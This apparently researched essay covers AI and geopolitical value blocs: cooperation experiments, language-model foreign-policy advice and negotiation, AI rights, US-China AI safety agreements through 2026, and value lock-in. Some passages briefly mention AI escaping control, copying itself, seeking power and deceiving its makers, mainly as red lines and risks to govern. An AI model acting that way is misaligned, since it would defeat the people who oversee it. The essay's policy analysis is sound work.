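The researchers trained agents on four games, using two learning methods. Two of the games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins, each have one obvious way to cooperate, and separately trained agents typically found it. The other two, the repeated version of the game above and a lopsided coin game, each have several ways to cooperate. In those two games, agents with the same principle cooperated slightly less well with strangers than with partners they had trained with, and agents with different principles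 cooperated much less well.

Stastny and colleagues scored the lopsided coin game so that 0 means complete failure and 1 means the best result as judged by one of the principles. When an agent that maximised the total met one that disliked inequality, the score was 0.12 in one pair of roles and 0.92 when the roles were swapped. This is probably because an agent that dislikes inequality takes extra coins when it is the worse-off player, and its partner punishes this as cheating. When it is better off, it has no reason to take extra. If so, different principles cause trouble mainly when each favours the side that holds it, as they tend to in politics.

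As a remedy, the researchers built agents that accept more than one principle. Before punishing a partner, such an agent checks whether the partner is following another principle on its list, and if so, it picks again from the list. Making only one of the two agents flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one was flexible.

An agent that will accept either principle ends up following a stubborn partner's principle, so each side has a reason to be stubborn. Developers could avoid this by agreeing on a principle before they deploy their agents, or by training agents to discuss which principle to use. Stastny and colleagues' agents also knew exactly what every outcome was worth to the other player, an advantage that governments lack.

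### AI systems as advisers and negotiators

Governments may come to rely on AI models in a crisis, and the models could lean toward certain responses. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 expert-written scenarios, such as a dispute over a border treaty. They swapped the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions, all in English. For each question, a model had to recommend one of two or three responses.

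The only statistically significant differences between the models were on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B both recommended force unusually often. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more restrained. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had two options, but usually chose a threat when it had three. Meta's larger Llama 3.1 70B recommended force far less often than the 8B model, so models from one company can differ as much as models from rival countries.

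All seven models recommended cooperating on international agreements more than three quarters of the time when advising each of five major powers. Claude and Qwen2 generally recommended it most often. Qwen2, the only Chinese model in the test, was therefore among the most likely to recommend signing agreements as well as using force.

Models also tended to recommend force more often to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports a follow-up test of eight models in which every model gave the United States, Britain and France more aggressive advice. If the United States and China consulted the same model, the United States would on average get more hawkish advice.

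A model could also misread a rival's intentions, adding to the confusion that Fearon describes. In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Jensen and Atalan want leaders to have a way to find out whether an alarming signal reflects official policy, a machine's error or deliberate manipulation.

Models from different companies also bargain differently. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max played buyer and seller in simulated supply-chain deals. How they split the gains depended heavily on which models were paired and which one was buying. When GPT-5.2 bought from a copy of itself, the buyer got 37.9 percent of the gains, but the paper cautions against treating this as a fixed trait that GPT-5.2 would carry into deals with other models.

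Whether two sides reach a bargain also depends on the negotiators' skill. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes 15,000 negotiations between five leading models. The strong models did about equally well whatever the item's value. The weaker ones did better only on expensive items, where a wider range of prices acceptable to both sides made up for their mistakes. A weak negotiator might therefore do worst between hostile rivals, who have a narrow range of deals that both would accept.

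AI negotiators may also miss the trades that different priorities make possible. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models bargain over several issues at once. Models told about the other side's priorities understood them well, but didn't reliably use that information to get more of what they wanted. Opening offers shaped the final deals more than either side's priorities did. Requiring the models to say what they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient. In the example about politics and religion, agents like these might settle for 5 points each when 8 each was available.

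None of this suggests that models negotiate or give advice in a distinctively American or Chinese way, but the evidence is thin. The supply-chain experiment and the test of seven models each included only one Chinese model, so there is no way to tell a national style from a company's style.

### Whether AI systems have rights

Blocs could find it harder to bargain over the moral status of AI. One bloc might decide that AI systems have rights, while another treats them as property. In *Nexus*, Harari suggests that societies that define people by their minds may be more willing to accept AIs as persons than those that define people by their bodies.

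At Davos, according to Digital Watch's transcript, he asked leaders what they would do if the United States made millions of AIs legal persons and the AIs then started companies. A country that shut those companies out might have to cut itself off from American finance.

Legal personhood doesn't require anyone to believe that an AI can suffer. Corporations are legal persons, and so are some rivers in New Zealand. Harari said there is "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything. He objects to legal personhood for AIs because he fears they could then own property and fund politicians without human oversight. The writer Arlene Goldbard quotes him as saying that "this is the moment you really lose control".

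So far, courts in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have treated AI similarly. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that an AI model can't be the author of a picture, and in 2025 a US appeals court ruled that a machine can't be an author under American copyright law. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but decided in 2020 that AI didn't need legal personality. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, mostly for publicity.

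The clearest disagreement is between American companies. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of AI models in April 2025, and that August it let some Claude models end abusive conversations. That month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious.

If blocs came to disagree, they could still make some deals. A bloc that cared about AI welfare could pay another to treat its systems better, as Victoria might pay someone to give up meat. But the bloc that was paid might not keep its side of the deal. In 1817 Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000 for a treaty to end the Spanish slave trade. Spain took the money, and traders kept shipping enslaved Africans to Cuba for decades. Ord also worries that people may start doing something objectionable in the hope that someone will pay them to stop. This would be easy with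 AI, because a government could run millions of extra copies of a model and ask for money to treat them well.

Safety agreements would be harder to reach. An agreement might require each side to test its models under pressure, retrain them and shut down any that proved dangerous. A bloc that had given AIs rights might consider some of this cruel, while its rival considered it the minimum needed for safety. The blocs couldn't simply keep their own rules, since a dangerous system in either one could harm both.

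Disagreement over AI rights could also upset a deal about something else. Suppose two blocs with a billion people each agree to share computing power in proportion to population. If one of them also counts 500 million AIs as persons, it will claim 60% of the computing power, while the other insists on an equal split. The first bloc could also raise its claim at any time by making more copies of its AIs.

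## What rival powers have managed to agree on AI safety

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed several times to limit the most dangerous technology they had, even though the Soviet Union was committed to the worldwide victory of communism and the United States was committed to preventing it. Their agreements show that opposed values alone do not make safety agreements impossible.

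### Treaties between declared enemies

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Talks on a complete ban had been stuck for years over underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance. The United States wanted to inspect at least seven suspicious sites a year, but the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, would accept no more than three. Once the negotiators left underground tests out, they finished in less than two weeks, because each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside its rival's territory.

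Fear helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war the previous October, and people in many countries worried about radioactive fallout in milk. The treaty also required little sacrifice, since the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before, nearly all of them underground.

Under the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither superpower wanted more nuclear rivals, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts, which left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

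China denounced the test ban as a fraud in 1963 and tested its first bomb a year later. It joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1992, under the same ruling party, when it had its own arsenal and the treaty mostly restricted others. The party's outlook had also changed by then, but China's changed interests probably explain the decision better.

A shared moral judgement doesn't guarantee safety either. The 1972 convention against biological weapons describes their use as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but it provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people.

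### Statements about AI from 2023 to May 2026

The first major statement on AI safety that both the United States and China endorsed came from a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions. They promised to study these risks together but set no limits on AI development.

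American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans complained that China was misusing the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this pledge in 2022, so repeating it required no new American concession.

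In May 2026, Donald Trump made the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). AI safety was not Washington's main interest in the visit, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

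Chinese academics put more weight on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving the subject into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Stanford University's DigiChina project asked specialists for their assessments, and its *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

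On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during this round of trade negotiations. The alert proposal left out chip export controls. This kept the safety talks away from the most bitter dispute, but it also ruled out the most obvious bargain, in which China might accept safety commitments in return for chips.

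Xi visited Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a channel for "SI incidents", and a next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a channel for "AI incidents", and a next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text didn't use the term.

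The difference in names is probably harmless. But a lawyer who read "super intelligence" in the specialists' sense, rather than the Trump administration's, could conclude that the channel doesn't cover any model in use today.

The missing definition of an incident matters more. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House gave none, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what the two sides would tell each other. American and Soviet negotiators were more precise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of nuclear risks that included an accident that might detonate a weapon, unidentified objects on missile warning systems, and planned missile launches beyond national territory towards the other country.

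People have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline. The 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end. Two months after the Washington summit, the public still didn't know who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

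Even a working hotline doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis hotlines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate close to China.

About a week after Xi left Washington, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced the voluntary accord with six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that even when he agreed to the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

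### What happened in November

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

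It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November, and the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no session. The governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the session. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that this conversation lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and farming. By early December, neither side appeared to have published a list of incidents, a testing method or anything else from the dialogue.

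The main reported result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said it covered "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, only "major" actions and operations. The difference matters because many warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, which the first version might forbid and the second would allow.

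Xinhua's account quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, but it doesn't mention military AI. Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

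The American and Chinese militaries have used similar words to mean different things before. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without defining "appropriate". In UN talks on autonomous weapons, China has proposed banning only those with several extreme features at once, such as having no way to stop them and learning to exceed human expectations. Few real weapons would meet that description. Both governments could therefore endorse human involvement without changing anything they were building.

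### Which promises either side could check

The agreements differ in how much one government could learn about whether the other was keeping its word:

| Date | What the two governments agreed | What one could check about the other |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | To recognise serious risks from AI and study them together | Whether it takes part in joint work |
| November 2024 | To keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing, without access to its command systems |
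| September 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | Whether it attends |
| September 2026 | To open a channel for AI incidents | Whether it answers, but not whether it reports everything |
| November 2026 | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account | Nothing, without access to its weapons and records |

The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Whether they sign it will be easy to check. But none of these promises limits how capable a model can be or how fast a company can develop one, or sets tests that a model must pass.

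A general statement can still lead to a real commitment. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated the sentence in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

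### What each side means by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Xinhua translated the concern Xi raised at Shenzhen as the "safety risks" of AI, while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) used "security risks". In English, "safety" suggests a concern about accidents, while "security" suggests a concern about enemies. In official Chinese use, *anquan* also covers threats to the political system, as in the safety standard for Chinese chatbots.

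Official documents from China, the United States and the European Union nevertheless have a good deal in common:

| | China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | America's AI Action Plan (2025) | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people | Calls for research on interpreting and controlling AI | One of four risks that developers who sign the code must assess |
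| Misuse | Cyberattacks and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks and help with the same weapons | Cyberattacks and help with the same weapons |
| Content | False information, discrimination, and threats to national and ideological security | Ideological bias, and censorship in Chinese models | Harmful manipulation of people |

All three documents treat misuse in much the same way, because an engineered virus would threaten people under any government. The Chinese framework describes loss of control more vividly than the American plan does. It also warns of "information cocoons", nearly the same phrase Harari uses.

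Scientists have agreed in more detail than governments have. In March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or deceive their makers. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. These are close to the four risks in the European code. All these people chose to work on safety, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments would accept, but it does show that being Chinese or American doesn't prevent people from agreeing on the worst dangers.

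The documents conflict over what a model should say. The American plan directs a government office to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The Chinese standard treats answers that damage the national image as unsafe. A single model could hardly satisfy both when asked about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But the two countries don't have to share a model or a rule, and each can regulate the answers its own public sees.

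China's broad meaning of security could still cause trouble for the incident channel. According to Stan, the United States proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. China's official doctrine makes political security, which includes the party's hold on power, the foundation of national security. If an American open-weight model started producing fluent calls for protests in Chinese cities, Beijing might consider this an incident the channel should cover, while Washington would consider it free speech. A short list of covered incidents, such as an escaped model or a cyberattack that nobody ordered, would avoid this problem.

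### Agreeing on practices without agreeing on reasons

Such a list doesn't require the two governments to agree on why the incidents are bad. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) make the general case in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argue that misunderstandings undermine trust between East Asia and the West more than fundamental disagreements do. One of their examples is China's social credit system, which Western articles have often described as a single score for every citizen when it was a collection of local experiments and blacklists.

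They also argue that countries can cooperate despite real disagreements. Countries can work together in some areas of AI and not others, and they can agree on a practice while justifying it differently. A Chinese official and an American official might both want AI models to refuse to help with bioweapons, the first for the sake of social stability and the second for the sake of individual rights. Similarly, the philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that the people who prepared the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

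Such agreements are weak when a new case comes up, because parties that accepted a rule for different reasons may extend it in different directions, as Beijing and Washington might with the protests. These agreements therefore work best with a specific rule that leaves few cases to interpretation, such as "no tests in the atmosphere" rather than "humans should be involved."

Some kinds of cooperation are also safer than others for the countries that take part. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of working with a rival on safety: it could speed up dangerous capabilities, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. The severity of these risks varies by subject, so "cooperation on AI safety" is too broad for a government to accept or reject as a whole.

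Bucknall and colleagues think two areas may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. The first is verification, meaning ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The second is shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for handling AI safely. Research on either reveals relatively little about how to build a better model. Joint design also helps verification, since neither side would trust a device or software that only its rival had examined.

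Bessent's plan to compare methods for testing models is harder to assess. Officials would risk little by exchanging general advice on how to run a test. But if they exchange detailed tests for whether a model can help make a virus, they may have to reveal what they know about making one, and each side would learn which dangerous abilities the other had thought of. The incident channel fits the category of protocols better, although a rival could learn from a warning about an escaped model how capable that model was.

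During the Cold War, the United States tried to help its rival make nuclear weapons safer. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build its own. A Soviet weapon that an unauthorised officer could fire was dangerous to Americans too, and knowing about the locks didn't make Soviet missiles more powerful. Sharing methods for preventing the theft of an AI model's weights might similarly make a rival safer without making its AI more powerful, but better techniques for controlling a model often make it more useful as well.

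### Proposals for a common standard

Some researchers want to go further and find values that everyone can accept. In He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Human Security Consensus*, a team at Nanjing University built what it calls a unified value scale. The researchers collected 1,126 incidents involving generative AI from news reports, public databases and official disclosures. Four of them labelled what had gone wrong in each case, then merged 31 initial concepts into 12 categories and three layers:

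1. Baseline human safety covers limits that apply everywhere, such as not encouraging suicide.
2. Universal alignment and integrity covers fairness, reliability and social trust, on which the researchers expect broad agreement.
3. Contextual and pluralistic values covers matters that can vary with culture and politics.

The layers divide the work sensibly, since countries could make the first binding, negotiate over the second and leave the third to national law. But values still affect a process that starts from incidents, because somebody has to decide what counts as an incident, and all the named researchers work at one Chinese university. They held back a quarter of the cases and could fit all of those into the existing categories, which shows that the scheme covers this collection but not that people elsewhere would choose the same categories.

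He and colleagues also tested six models on 90 text prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scoring the answers from 0 to 10:

| Model | Baseline safety | Alignment and integrity | Contextual values | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.86 | 9.48 | 9.41 | 9.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.31 | 9.05 | 9.24 | 9.20 |
| Qwen3 | 8.27 | 7.61 | 7.66 | 7.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.78 | 7.77 | 6.46 | 7.34 |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.28 | 5.87 | 7.08 | 7.07 |
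| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.13 | 4.73 | 5.89 | 5.58 |

The models' scores don't divide neatly by country. Qwen3 scored higher than two of the four American models, and the gap between the two Chinese models was larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages. On average, the models did slightly worse in the second layer (7.42) than in the third (7.62), where cultures differ most, so their failures weren't concentrated there. Human reviewers checked 648 of the 1,620 scores and changed only 17, but they started from GPT-5.2's scores, which may have influenced them.

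The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes common institutions. The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, wants a framework centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the report. They also wrote the 2020 paper on cooperation between cultures, with others. Most contributors are from Chinese companies, universities and state bodies, but some are from Britain, Germany, Russia, Brazil and Sri Lanka.

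The report argues that AI needs common rules because its risks cross borders and national regulation can't contain them. It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, though some of that increase must reflect wider use of AI and more reporting. Few American officials would dispute that the risks cross borders, but they would object to other parts of the report, such as its criticism of countries that use "export controls and technological blockades" and its vision of a "community with a shared future for humankind", one of Xi's best-known slogans. The paper by He and colleagues opens with a similar slogan about cyberspace. Wording like this makes a technical proposal look like Chinese foreign policy, and it would be easy to leave out.

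The United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN in 2024. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution, on trustworthy AI, in March and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, in July. Neither is binding. In August 2025, the Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. In February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour of the panel's 40 members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

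After the Washington summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". Two days later, China's Foreign Ministry said that the UN should be the main channel but that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The disagreement over the UN has prevented a global agreement with American support, but not bilateral talks.

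### How much of the failure comes from values

Three years after the Bletchley summit, the two leading AI powers have no agreement that limits dangerous AI. Most of the specific failures to agree have better explanations than incompatible values, although someone who expects value blocs to be unable to cooperate could cite the lack of an agreement as confirmation.

The United States rejects global AI rules from its allies as much as from China. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, while China, France, Germany and Japan signed it. The Trump administration has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. If Chinese values were the obstacle, the United States would probably be more open to rules that democracies propose.

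Competition explains the limits of agreement better than differences in values do. Trump gave America's lead as his reason for avoiding new guardrails, and Bessent told CNBC that keeping this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The American rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China reasons in a similar way about nuclear weapons, refusing to negotiate cuts with the United States and Russia because its own arsenal is much smaller. Whatever their values, countries don't want to slow down when they are ahead or lock in their disadvantage when they are behind.

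Each side also suspects that the other's safety concerns are a trick. In September, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. When the head of Anthropic expressed the same fears, Chinese state media dismissed them as an attempt to help America win. A shared way to verify what each side is doing could reduce this suspicion. Cold War negotiators had seismometers and air samples to detect nuclear tests, but nobody has yet shown that a government can reliably detect a secret training run or an unreported AI accident in another country.

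Shared values have still made some agreement easier. In September 2024, the United States, Britain and the EU signed a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. China is not a party and seems unlikely to accept a treaty on AI and democracy. But the treaty exempts national security and sets no limits on the most capable models. The democracies have agreed on little more with each other about those models than they have with China.

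A country's political system can also affect how easily others can check its promises. In the United States, journalists, courts and company whistleblowers sometimes expose what an AI developer would rather hide. Chinese developers face much less of this scrutiny, so an American negotiator has reason to demand stronger checks from China than from Britain. The Soviet Union's fear of inspectors also came from its political system. That fear kept underground tests out of the 1963 nuclear test ban, so opposed political values narrowed the agreement but did not prevent it.

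Differences in values probably explain most of the dispute over content and part of the dispute over the UN, but little of the failure to limit dangerous AI. American policy on such limits changes much faster than national values, which change over decades. The Biden administration negotiated with China over AI and nuclear weapons. Within about a week, Trump both agreed to a safety dialogue and rejected calls for safety cooperation.

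## Whether a division could become permanent, and whether uniformity would be safer

Past divisions over values have ended through conquest, foreign trade and contact, and migration. The Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire about a century after it was founded, and a crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. East Germany built a wall in 1961 to stop its people leaving for the West, and the country ceased to exist within a year of the wall's opening in 1989.

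Rulers also die, and people change their minds. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and China began its market reforms about two years after Mao's. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

### How AI could remove the causes of change

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove all these causes of change. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper is mainly about whether near-permanent institutions would be possible, and much less about whether anyone would build them.

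A lasting institution needs an exact record of its purpose. Written laws are a poor record because, once the people who wrote them have died, nobody can ask them about cases they never considered. An institution with AGI could store an artificial mind that had discussed the founders' wishes with them at length, and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

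Keeping several copies protects the record from errors. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of corruption before the next check, and the institution trusts the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five, about once in 100,000. These figures assume the copies fail independently, so the institution would store them too far apart for one earthquake to destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this step solid, though exact storage also preserves the founders' mistakes.

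The institution then has to act on the record without relying on people. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or officials stopped obeying them, and AI systems could do those jobs instead. This step assumes that developers can give AI systems exactly the goals they intend, which they can't yet do. They can't even fully stop a model from describing China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this easier, because human-level AI would be enough and the institution could ban rival systems instead of competing with them.

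Even AI systems with the right goals might drift as they learn. The institution could often reset them to an earlier state, have less experienced copies check their work, and put hard questions to many copies that had learned the facts in different orders. If some argument still kept changing the systems' judgements, the institution could keep them away from it or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could almost eliminate drift. They are most confident about a civilization that is willing to stagnate, which a bloc with active rivals could hardly risk.

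The last requirement is security against outsiders. The argument assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which could watch everyone. In 2022, renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched constantly. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost per person would fall to about $2,400 a year after two decades. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

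A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which each period in power provides the means to secure a longer one. Suppose a government has a 20 percent chance of losing power in its first 10 years, a 10 percent chance in the next 20, a 5 percent chance in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is about 65 percent. If the risk stayed at 20 percent in every period, the government would have an 11 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. These figures are invented, but they show that whether a government could be permanent depends on whether its risk of losing power keeps falling.

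In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called lock-in a weak point of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail about how lock-in could work. They also cite an analysis suggesting that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, so removing one cause of change may do little to prevent change while the others remain.

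### Whether several blocs could each lock in their values

That argument describes a single dominant institution. Riedel's definition, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, also depends on a single decision-maker at the top of the world order whose values never change. A permanent division between two or three blocs is harder to achieve, because each bloc has to survive the others. The frozen boundaries in Axelrod's model need no protection, because nobody in the model can conquer a neighbour.

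MacAskill describes two ways several powers might last. The first is that defence might become so much easier than attack that even a weak bloc could hold its territory. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but only until attackers learned to overcome them. He thinks such an advantage could last if it still held once nothing important was left to invent, perhaps between groups that had settled different star systems.

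The blocs could also sign a treaty and have AI enforce it. Each would build the terms into all its military and police AI, and let the other inspect those systems. This could solve the problem Fearon described, in which a rising power can't make its promises binding. But it would require reliable ways to read an AI's goals from its parameters, and governments willing to show a rival some of their most secret systems.

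A permanent division is hard to reconcile with the claim that value blocs can't cooperate. Without cooperation, the division lasts only until one bloc can overpower the other. Blocs that can reach a settlement firm enough to last indefinitely can presumably also agree on rules for dangerous AI. The exception is a lasting advantage for defence, which would let blocs coexist without agreeing on anything.

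Such an advantage might not be enough, because a bloc could outgrow its rivals without attacking them. *How to make the future better* suggests that a country with a temporary lead could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system, which might provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth.

### A church that shuts out the world

A small community might keep its values fixed more easily than a bloc could, because the country around it protects it. In one thought experiment, conservative Christians homeschool their children, and their descendants still teach in the year 3000 that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old.

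The scenario assumes that neither AI nor a small group of people seizes power, that governments share out the wealth AI creates so nobody has to work, and that no central authority decides how far AI may shield people from other views. Under these conditions, the outside world becomes more frightening as AI makes media more addictive and makes it worthwhile to manipulate ordinary people one by one.

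AI also makes it easier for communities to isolate themselves. Parents who want to keep out mainstream culture now have to vet every book and film, and often settle for inferior substitutes. AI could write them thousands of gripping novels that fit their faith, teach their children advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message the children receive. Children from closed communities often lack the qualifications and contacts to find good jobs, but this wouldn't matter if nobody needed a job. If medicine also stopped people ageing, the same elders could run a church for a thousand years.

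Many people care more about a particular belief than about following the evidence, so an optimist can't assume that careful thought would make them want to follow it. If an AI told them their faith was unfounded, they could switch to another AI that didn't. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, makes a similar point about politicians, who pick advisers to help carry out their worldview rather than to question it.

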